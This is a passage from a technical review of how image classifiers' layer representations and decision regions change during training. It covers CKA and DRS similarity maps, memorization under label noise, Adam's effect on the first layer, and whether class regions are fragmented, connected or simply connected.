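With 20% label noise, ResNet-18 shows double descent over its training epochs, and its test error peaks around when it begins to fit the training data perfectly. With clean labels, the peak disappears. Sharon and Dar compared the two cases and found that the deeper layers change much more when double descent occurs. At the fourth network block and the output layer, CKA is noticeably lower even between nearby epochs.

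Using probe accuracy alone, Sharon and Dar report a related finding: when the whole network showed double descent, only the probes at deeper layers showed it in their test error. They conclude that deeper-layer features play a crucial role in causing double descent.

That conclusion is a little too strong. A probe on the last representation is almost a retrained copy of the network's final step, so its error should follow the network's. A linear probe on an early layer probably cannot fit thousands of wrong labels scattered among similar images in ten epochs, so it could not reproduce the peak even if that layer had contributed to it. The result shows where wrong labels become easy for a linear classifier to fit, which may not be where the network's memorization begins.

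Stephenson and colleagues (2021), among others, also located memorization in the later layers. But a deep layer of a network that has memorized wrong labels can still separate the true classes quite well. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained several networks on partly random labels and fitted probes to their layers using the same corrupted labels. Their main probe fits a subspace to the representations of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's representation.

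Each training image received a random label with probability 80%. Since a random label is sometimes the correct one, this changed about 72% of the labels. A fully connected network trained on handwritten digits with these labels got 34% of test images right, but a probe on its later layers got over 80%. For a small convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing, the figures were 25% and about 75%. Ordinary linear probes did about as well overall.

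The benefit was smaller when fewer labels were wrong. With the probability at 40%, the best probe on ResNet-18 was 20% more accurate than the network, in relative terms. At a probability of 20%, the closest to Sharon and Dar's setting, the best probe was very slightly less accurate than the network. Ketha and Ramaswamy chose the best layer by its test accuracy, so these comparisons favour the probes.

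Alain and Bengio had expected probes on networks that fit random labels to be "entirely meaningless". These results suggest otherwise, but a high score on handwritten digits is weak evidence that the network retained anything useful. When all the network's training labels were random, a probe trained on the true labels still got 95% on the digits, but Alain and Bengio's probes on an untrained network got about 98% on the same dataset.

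### The first layer under Adam

The first convolution of ResNet-18 changes less during training than any other layer, and its CKA with its random initial state stays high throughout. This CKA is close to 1 in Sharon and Dar's runs. Kornblith and colleagues had found a CKA slightly above 0.8 between the first layers of a trained and an untrained convolutional network.

Within this narrow range, the layer first moves away from its random start and then moves back toward it. Once the network fits all its training images, the layer is more similar to its untrained state than to its state in earlier epochs, when test error was low but some training images were not yet fitted. Sharon and Dar varied several settings to find out when this happens.

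| Setting | Does the first layer drift back? |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 at standard width (k = 64), Adam | Yes |
| Width k = 52, Adam | Yes, much as at standard width |
| Width k = 42 or 32, Adam | No |
| Standard width, Adam with ε = 0.01 | No |
| Standard width, SGD | No |
| Two-layer convolutional network, Adam | Yes |

The effect also appeared in a two-layer network trained on only 1,000 images of clothing, so it does not depend on ResNet's shortcut connections. The narrower ResNets fit the data perfectly without showing the effect, so fitting the data is not enough to produce it. Adding weight decay to Adam made the standard network behave more like the one with k = 52 and lowered the first layer's CKA by a few percentage points.

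The constant ε in the table is a small number, normally 0.00000001, that Adam adds to the recent size of a weight's gradients to avoid dividing by zero. If the gradient of a weight stays near g and the learning rate is η, the step is roughly

η·g / (|g| + ε).

If the learning rate η is 0.0001 and the gradient g is 0.00001, Adam's step is almost exactly 0.0001 with the usual ε. With ε = 0.01, it is about 0.0000001, a thousand times smaller. Gradients become very small once a network fits its data, and SGD's steps shrink with them. Adam's steps shrink much less, so it can keep changing the first layer long after the training error has reached zero.

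Raising ε to 0.01 effectively turns this adjustment off, and the layer no longer drifts back. In the network with k = 42, the gradients were large compared with the usual ε, so the adjustment was active, but the layer did not drift back. Sharon and Dar conclude that the adjustment is necessary but not sufficient for the drift back.

A large ε also makes the late steps far smaller, so the layer in the ε test may have stayed where it was simply because the steps were so small. Raising the learning rate together with ε would help to distinguish this explanation from the original one. Sharon and Dar raise the possibility of a deeper cause, based on a mathematical analysis by Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024). That analysis found that Adam's implicit preference among solutions can reverse late in training. *When Representations Align* (2024) provides independent evidence that Adam changes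 how representations develop. It derives a theory of representation learning for ordinary gradient descent, and the theory's predictions are a poor fit for a network trained with Adam, especially early in training.

Late in training, the first layer resembled an unrelated set of random weights almost as closely as it did its own starting weights, so it had not recovered its particular starting filters.

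A short calculation suggests why the choice of random initialization would matter little. If a convolution has many filters with independent random weights that average zero, the dot product between two images' representations is, on average, proportional to the dot product between their pixels, except that pixels at the edge count slightly less. CKA depends only on such dot products, so most random first layers should have high CKA with one another and with the raw pixels. The layer may therefore be returning to an arrangement close to that of the pixels. Computing its CKA with the pixels at each epoch would test this.

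DRS also shows the drift back toward the random start, but it varies over a wider range than CKA and shows the return as temporary. By the end of training, the probe's decision regions may again differ from those at the start.

Sharon and Dar take the wider range as a sign that the layer's task-specific features change considerably. But a fall of 0.1 in DRS is not equivalent to a fall of 0.1 in CKA, so the ranges cannot be compared directly. The return may also look temporary only because the probes train for just ten epochs. If the filters grow late in training, the probe makes more progress in that time and its regions change, while CKA is unaffected. Rescaling each activation to the same variance before fitting the probes would be a simple way to check this.

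The maps of individual planes agree with the DRS results. Under Adam, the first-layer regions look roughly the same late in training as at the start, while under SGD they change and then stabilize.

Probe accuracy is of little use here. An ideal probe's accuracy would hardly change, and a briefly trained probe's accuracy might fall back to its starting value whether or not the old boundaries had returned.

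### Does memorization fragment the layers?

To fit an atypical image, a network may have to create a small region around it inside another class's region. If so, fragmentation should rise during memorization. Sharon and Dar counted fragments during six training runs without added label noise, both for the probes at several layers and for the network's output.

| Network | Dataset | Optimizer | Fragmentation during training |
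|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | Adam | Rises during memorization, falls somewhat, then levels off |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | SGD | Rises during memorization, then levels off |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | Adam | Rises during memorization, then levels off |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | SGD | Rises during memorization, then levels off |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Adam | Hardly changes |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | SGD | Changes little |

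The rises occurred at the output and the intermediate and deep layers. A rise at the first convolution would be hard to produce because a linear probe there can have at most one fragment per class on each plane.

The ResNet-18 result on CIFAR-10 is an important exception because this is the most studied combination of network and dataset. It agrees with the region counts that Li, Xu and colleagues found for the same kind of network, which stayed nearly constant after epoch 20 while the generalization gap almost tripled. A network can therefore memorize its last training images without a visible rise in average fragmentation.

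The way the score samples images may explain part of the exception. Each plane goes through three random training images. If 5% of images need to be memorized, only 14% of planes contain at least one of them, compared with 58% of planes if 25% of images do. If each such image adds one fragment to its plane, the average rises by 0.15 fragments in the first case and 0.75 in the second. A real increase in ResNet-18 could therefore be too small to see in the average, while the same process in a ViT would be obvious. Choosing triplets that each contain an atypical image would make the test much more sensitive.

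This does not explain why fragmentation rose on SVHN, since convolutional networks usually classify SVHN at least as accurately as CIFAR-10 and so should not have more to memorize. Many SVHN images include parts of neighbouring digits, which might produce more complicated boundaries, but nobody has tested this. The evidence covers only two datasets for ResNet-18 and one for the ViT, so the safest conclusion is that memorization can fragment a layer's decision regions but need not.

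Probe accuracy could show when a layer's probe begins to fit atypical images, but not whether the probe does so by extending a large decision region or by creating new regions. The fragmentation results are therefore the clearest example of information that accuracy doesn't provide.

Swaminathan and Akgün examined decision regions differently, by counting the small pieces they needed to build a surface inside a single class region. The count neither rose nor fell consistently across epochs 1, 3, 10 and 30 of two training runs. They tested whole networks instead of layers, and 30 epochs may be too few to include much memorization.

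### How reliable are the results?

Chance differences between separately trained probes cannot easily explain the similarity blocks, because they would lower the similarity of all pairs of epochs by about the same amount and would not produce squares with sharp edges. Neighbouring epochs also give a rough upper limit on the effect of chance. If late epochs five apart have a DRS of 0.95, chance and real change together account for only 5% disagreement.

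Short probe training is a more serious problem because its effects are systematic. If the scale of a layer's activations changes when perfect fitting begins, the change will affect all later probes in the same way, and the map could show a transition that an ideal probe would not. A uniform change of scale does not affect CKA, so a transition that appears on both maps is more convincing than one that appears only in DRS. Most of the main findings about phases appear on both maps, but the late change in the first layer, after its return towards the random start, does not.

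Sharon and Dar list 22 training settings for CKA but show DRS maps for only seven, because of the computation required. Only one of the seven includes label noise. None uses Tiny ImageNet, so neither region score has been tested on the layers of networks with more than ten classes. The summary of settings also lists no repeated runs with different starting weights, which would show how much the timing and clarity of the similarity blocks vary by chance.

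No other group appears to have replicated the study or used its layer scores. *Kernel Reboot* (Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues, 2026) cites it only in passing, to support the general claim that real networks keep refining their features throughout training.

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) takes one layer of a ViT after one epoch and computes its CKA with every sampled combination of layer and epoch. Sharon and Dar's maps compare each layer only with itself at other points in training. If training moved a feature from the eighth layer to the ninth, their maps would show a change at both layers but not that the feature had moved.

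## Do separate patches in a plane mean that a class region is broken up?

Separate patches in a plane do not necessarily mean that a class region is broken up. A horizontal line through both arms of a U-shaped region meets it in two separate pieces, even though the arms join at the bottom. Similarly, a triplet plane is a two-dimensional slice of the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, so two "frog" patches that look separate on the plane may be connected through the other 3,070 dimensions.

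A map of a plane can therefore show that two images belong to the same connected piece of a class region, but not that they belong to separate pieces. If they lie in the same patch, the plane contains a path between them that stays in the region (provided the grid has not missed a gap). If they lie in different patches, a path outside the plane may still connect them. A plane can also miss some pieces of a region altogether, so the number of fragments is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of pieces.

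### When can a region be in several pieces?

Networks can produce class regions that really are disconnected. In the earlier example of numbers near zero and far from zero, the "far" region has two pieces, and any path along the number line from one piece to the other must cross the "near" region.

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) proved in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* that every decision region is a single connected piece in some narrow networks. Their theorem requires that no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, counting the input as the first layer. The activation function must be reversible, like the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. The weight matrices must also have full rank, which is almost always true in practice.

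The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, each region is convex and therefore connected. If a layer is no wider than its input, the set of inputs that it sends into a connected region is also connected. The argument fails for a wider layer because its outputs fill only part of the space, and a connected region can overlap that part in two separate places. This happens in the near-and-far network, which has one input and two neurons.

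Standard image classifiers do not meet the conditions. The first convolution of ResNet-18 turns 3,072 numbers into 65,536. The network also uses ordinary ReLUs, and Nguyen and colleagues constructed a ReLU network with only two neurons per layer that has a disconnected decision region. So we can't tell from the architecture alone whether the regions are connected.

A class region can be connected and still include images that the network misclassifies. Nguyen and colleagues rotated a single handwritten 1 to make two classes, one of digits within 5 degrees of the original and the other of digits tilted by 15 to 20 degrees to either side. They trained a network narrow enough for the theorem to apply, and it fitted the images perfectly. Its region for tilted digits therefore had to be connected, and they found a path within it from the left-tilted to the right-tilted digits. The path passed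 through an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to change the prediction, which looked like an upright 1 but was classified as tilted.

### Paths between images of one class

In *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks* (2018), the published version of their 2017 paper, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave the first experimental evidence that large image classifiers have connected class regions. To connect two images with the same predicted class, they try the straight line between them. If the line leaves the class, they take its midpoint and, if that is also outside the class, move it by the smallest change that brings it back. They repeat this on the segments joining the midpoint to each image, until every sampled point on the path has the same class as the two images.

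They tested CaffeNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, on 1,000 pairs in each of three settings, and found a path every time:

- both images were ordinary photographs
- one was a photograph of something else, altered just enough to get the same label
- one was random static, altered in the same way

The second setting is the most relevant to fragments. In these tests, images that a network mislabeled after a tiny alteration, such as a photograph of a truck labeled "frog", were connected to real members of the class the network assigned them, even though they may look like isolated errors on a map.

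The regions were connected but not convex. In one cross-section, the straight line between two images of the same class crossed four other regions. Random blends of two images from one class stayed in that class about 80% of the time, while blends of five or more usually did not.

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained a small network to distinguish CIFAR-10 ships from airplanes, then examined the straight lines between all pairs of correctly classified test ships. On 11% of the lines, the class changed to "airplane" and back, so counting fragments along those lines would make the ship region look broken up. But every pair of ships was connected by a chain of straight lines that stayed within the ship region, passing through other ships where necessary.

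Their conclusion that the region is star-shaped does not follow. A star-shaped region must contain a point from which straight lines reach every other point without leaving the region, and chains do not show that such a point exists. The network also had only two classes, so fewer other regions were in the way than in an ordinary classifier.

Two patches that look well separated on a plane may be connected by a path that goes around the region between them and hardly leaves the plane. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) chose pairs of ImageNet photographs that a convolutional network, GoogLeNet, classified correctly with near certainty. They found the point with the highest loss on the line between the two images, then adjusted it in directions perpendicular to the line. In their main example, the largest change to a pixel was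 1% to 5% of the image's maximum pixel value. The loss then stayed below 0.001 along the straight segments joining this point to the two images, so the network gave the correct class a probability above 99.9% throughout.

Vrabel and colleagues also found such connections in untrained networks. They conjecture that regions are connected mainly because the space has so many dimensions that an obstacle is unlikely to block every path. If they are right, we can infer little about what a network has learned from finding that a region is connected.

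### Can a surface fill the loop?

A region can be connected and still have a hole, like a ring. A loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. A connected region in which every loop can shrink to a point is called simply connected.

Such holes can exist even in a space with many dimensions. In a room, a loop of string can slip off a ball hanging in the air, but not off a pole that runs from floor to ceiling. In the space of CIFAR-10 images, the equivalent of the pole is an obstacle that extends without limit in 3,070 of the 3,072 dimensions.

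Swaminathan and Akgün looked for holes by trying to fill loops with surfaces. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose four images that the network assigns to the same class, and connect them in a loop with Fawzi and colleagues' method.
2. Stretch a simple sheet between the images. Each point on it is the blend (1 − u)(1 − v)x₁ + u(1 − v)x₂ + uvx₃ + (1 − u)vx₄, with u and v between 0 and 1.
3. Check the predicted class on a grid of points, and accept the sheet if they all match.
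4. Otherwise, divide the sheet into four patches. If a new corner inside the loop has the wrong class, move it slightly to restore the class. Then check each patch in the same way.
5. Keep dividing the patches that fail. Once a patch is smaller than about half a brightness level per pixel value, check only its corners. If larger patches still fail after 14 rounds of division, count the loop as unresolved.

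They tested one loop for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on six pretrained networks. Two of the networks, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, are transformers, and the other four are convolutional.

| Network | Loops filled | First sheet accepted | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
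| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The procedure filled all 6,000 loops, each in at most ten rounds. The first, unbent sheet passed in only 6.5% to 41.5% of cases. The other unbent sheets contained points of other classes, much as triplet planes contain foreign fragments, but bending the sheets avoided those classes at every point the procedure checked.

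The bends were often slight. In three surfaces that Swaminathan and Akgün examined closely, every corner ended up within about 0.05 brightness levels of the average of the points it was created between. These shifts can add up over several rounds, so the whole surface may have moved further.

In the three newer networks (ConvNeXt-Tiny, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T), loops were easier to fill. But each network had its own set of images, so the differences may not be due to architecture.

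A second experiment compared trained and untrained versions of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100. In the untrained versions, each class's average score was subtracted, as described earlier. The procedure filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the adjusted untrained ones. On the first sheet, about 82% of the sampled points had the right class in the trained networks, compared with 7% in the untrained ones.

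The untrained networks' regions may have holes, or they may be so thin and winding that 14 rounds were not enough to fill the 643 unresolved loops. The result is consistent with Vrabel and colleagues' finding of paths in untrained networks, because filling a loop is harder than connecting two points. It suggests that training produces broader regions, although the adjustment also changes the regions and may account for part of the difference.

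### What can a finite number of points prove?

Filling every loop would be weak evidence if the procedure also filled loops around real holes, so Swaminathan and Akgün built an artificial region that is a ring in two dimensions and unrestricted in the other 3,070. No surface inside this region can fill a loop around the hole.

When the hole had a radius of 12 brightness levels, 14,732 patches were unresolved after 14 rounds, while a loop beside the hole needed only one patch. The software's original success flag was positive in both cases, so the researchers had to count unresolved patches separately. The number of unresolved patches fell to 1,456 for a radius of 4, 96 for a radius of 1, and 24 for a radius of 0.5, the smallest hole the procedure detected.

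The evidence for simple connectedness therefore holds only at the tested resolution. Testing at a finer resolution takes much more computation. On 112 ImageNet loops, reducing the size limit from 1 brightness level to 0.125 increased the average number of patches 36-fold. Across three other resolutions, 13 of 588 attempts failed because the procedure could not restore a corner to the right class.

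Each ImageNet loop connects four images that the network already assigns to the class. The test would therefore also miss a small, isolated piece of the region that contains none of these images, however fine the resolution.

The networks in which Somepalli and colleagues found fragments near the interpolation threshold had learned deliberately wrong labels. None of the path or surface experiments used such networks, so the patch around a mislabelled image could be isolated from the rest of its class region or connected to it outside the plane. Fawzi and colleagues' results for altered photographs of other classes make a connection more plausible. A direct test would be to search for paths within the class region from mislabelled training images to correctly labelled ones with the same label.

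### What a fragment count measures

The fragmentation score measures how often the predicted class changes along flat cuts near the data. On a straight line, the number of fragments is the number of class changes plus one. On a plane, each boundary curve that forms a closed loop or runs from edge to edge adds one fragment, as long as the curves do not meet.

The score is more closely related to convexity than to connectedness. A region is convex if and only if no straight line meets it in more than one piece. If a class has two separate fragments on one plane, a straight line between them must leave the class, so the region is not convex, though it may still be connected.

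When fragmentation peaks at a width of k = 10, the predicted class changes more often along a straight line from one training image towards another. This can still be a sign of poor generalization, since a new image may fall in a patch of another class, but it does not mean that the class regions have split into disconnected pieces.

The same applies to scores taken at a layer. If a class forms several fragments on a plane of images, the layers before the linear probe have bent the plane, but the fragments may still connect elsewhere in image space. The path and surface experiments tested only whole networks, though the same searches would work on a probe.

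### What two-dimensional cuts omit

Paiton and colleagues found the 50 or so directions in which a boundary lies close to an image by searching for the smallest change that altered the prediction, then for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on. They did this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, and also measured the distance to the boundary in random directions between the directions they had found.

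The distance grew slowly and smoothly with the number of dimensions, which is evidence against boundaries coming close to an image only at a few sharp spikes. In an ordinarily trained network, changes of length 0.25 reduced accuracy from 95% to 2% in the closest direction and to 10% in the tenth closest. A change of that length is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about one of its 256 brightness levels. On a triplet plane through images 10 units apart, it is about the distance between neighbouring grid points.

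Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data, moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter. With the same change of 0.25, accuracy fell from 91% to 80% in the closest direction and did not fall in the tenth. The training method affected the boundaries' distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

A two-dimensional cut can also misrepresent the shape of a boundary. Paiton and colleagues found that, at every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, like a saddle. A cut shows only one curve through such a point, so the region can appear to bulge outward in one plane and inward in another.

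Measurements by Fawzi and colleagues help explain why triplet planes rarely include the most sensitive directions. For two small CIFAR-10 networks, they identified 200 directions, shared by many images, in which the boundary curves strongly. They then measured the fraction of a change's length that lies in the space these directions span. For one network, this fraction was 0.64 for adversarial changes, 0.25 for random ones, and 0.10 for the difference between two images. Triplet planes are built from differences between images, so they mostly show the directions in which the network is least sensitive.

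### Affine pieces and decision regions

Research on ReLU networks often counts a different kind of region, the flat-sided affine pieces described earlier. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls these affine regions. Crossing from one piece to the next changes the formula for the scores, but usually not the predicted class.

The near-and-far example has two affine pieces but three fragments, and the "near" fragment covers parts of both pieces.

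The two counts can also have opposite meanings. In *SplineCam*, Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) found more affine pieces around test images when they trained one network on altered copies of its images, and interpreted this as a sign of better generalization. More fragments of a class region, by contrast, usually go with worse generalization. When Qi and colleagues gave small fully connected networks more and more randomly labelled points to learn, the number of affine pieces fell sharply, and in the hardest cases the networks often failed to form useful decision boundaries. A study that reports "the number of regions" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which kind.

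### What exact methods gain over a grid

SplineCam computes the affine pieces and the decision boundary on a plane exactly, without sampling. It starts with a polygon, such as the rectangle around three images. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines divide the polygon into smaller ones. Within each smaller polygon, the first layer is affine, so the neurons of the second layer also switch along straight lines. The method repeats this division for every layer.

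In a final polygon, the last representation is Ax + b for some matrix A and vector b. The scores of classes i and j then differ by

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·(Ax + b) + bᵢ − bⱼ,

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the last layer's weights and constant for class i. This expression is affine in x, so it equals zero along a straight line unless it is constant. The boundary on the plane is therefore a finite set of straight segments. *SplineCam* gives the result for two-class networks, and *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) proves it for any pair of classes.

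An exact map cannot miss a small patch between grid points or a narrow corridor between two large patches. It also needs no rule about diagonal neighbours, because two polygons of the same class connect if they share a stretch of edge. One could compute an exact fragmentation score by joining such polygons and counting the regions that result.

The main drawback is computing time. Humayun and colleagues needed about seven minutes to find 1,000 affine pieces for VGG16, a convolutional network with 138 million parameters. At that rate, 500 planes with only 1,000 pieces each would take 58 hours, and repeating this for the 1,120 moments in training that Sharon and Dar sampled would take more than seven years. A smaller network would be faster, but a plane through three different photographs may cross far more than 1,000 pieces. The method also works only on piecewise-linear networks, which rules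 out standard vision transformers.

A grid is still a reasonable way to find large features. In *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, Balestriero (2024) compared exact enumeration of affine pieces with random sampling. Sampling found the large pieces efficiently, but the computation needed to find the small ones grew exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

Even an exact map of a plane cannot show whether two patches connect outside it. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) prove that an affine piece in a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs has at most 2d neighbours on average. This limit is 6,144 for CIFAR-10 images but only four on a plane, so a plane can miss nearly all of a piece's neighbours. Determining exactly whether two patches connect would require following the pieces through the full input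 space. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the input dimension, and Gaines and Bi describe computing all of them as intractable for most networks.
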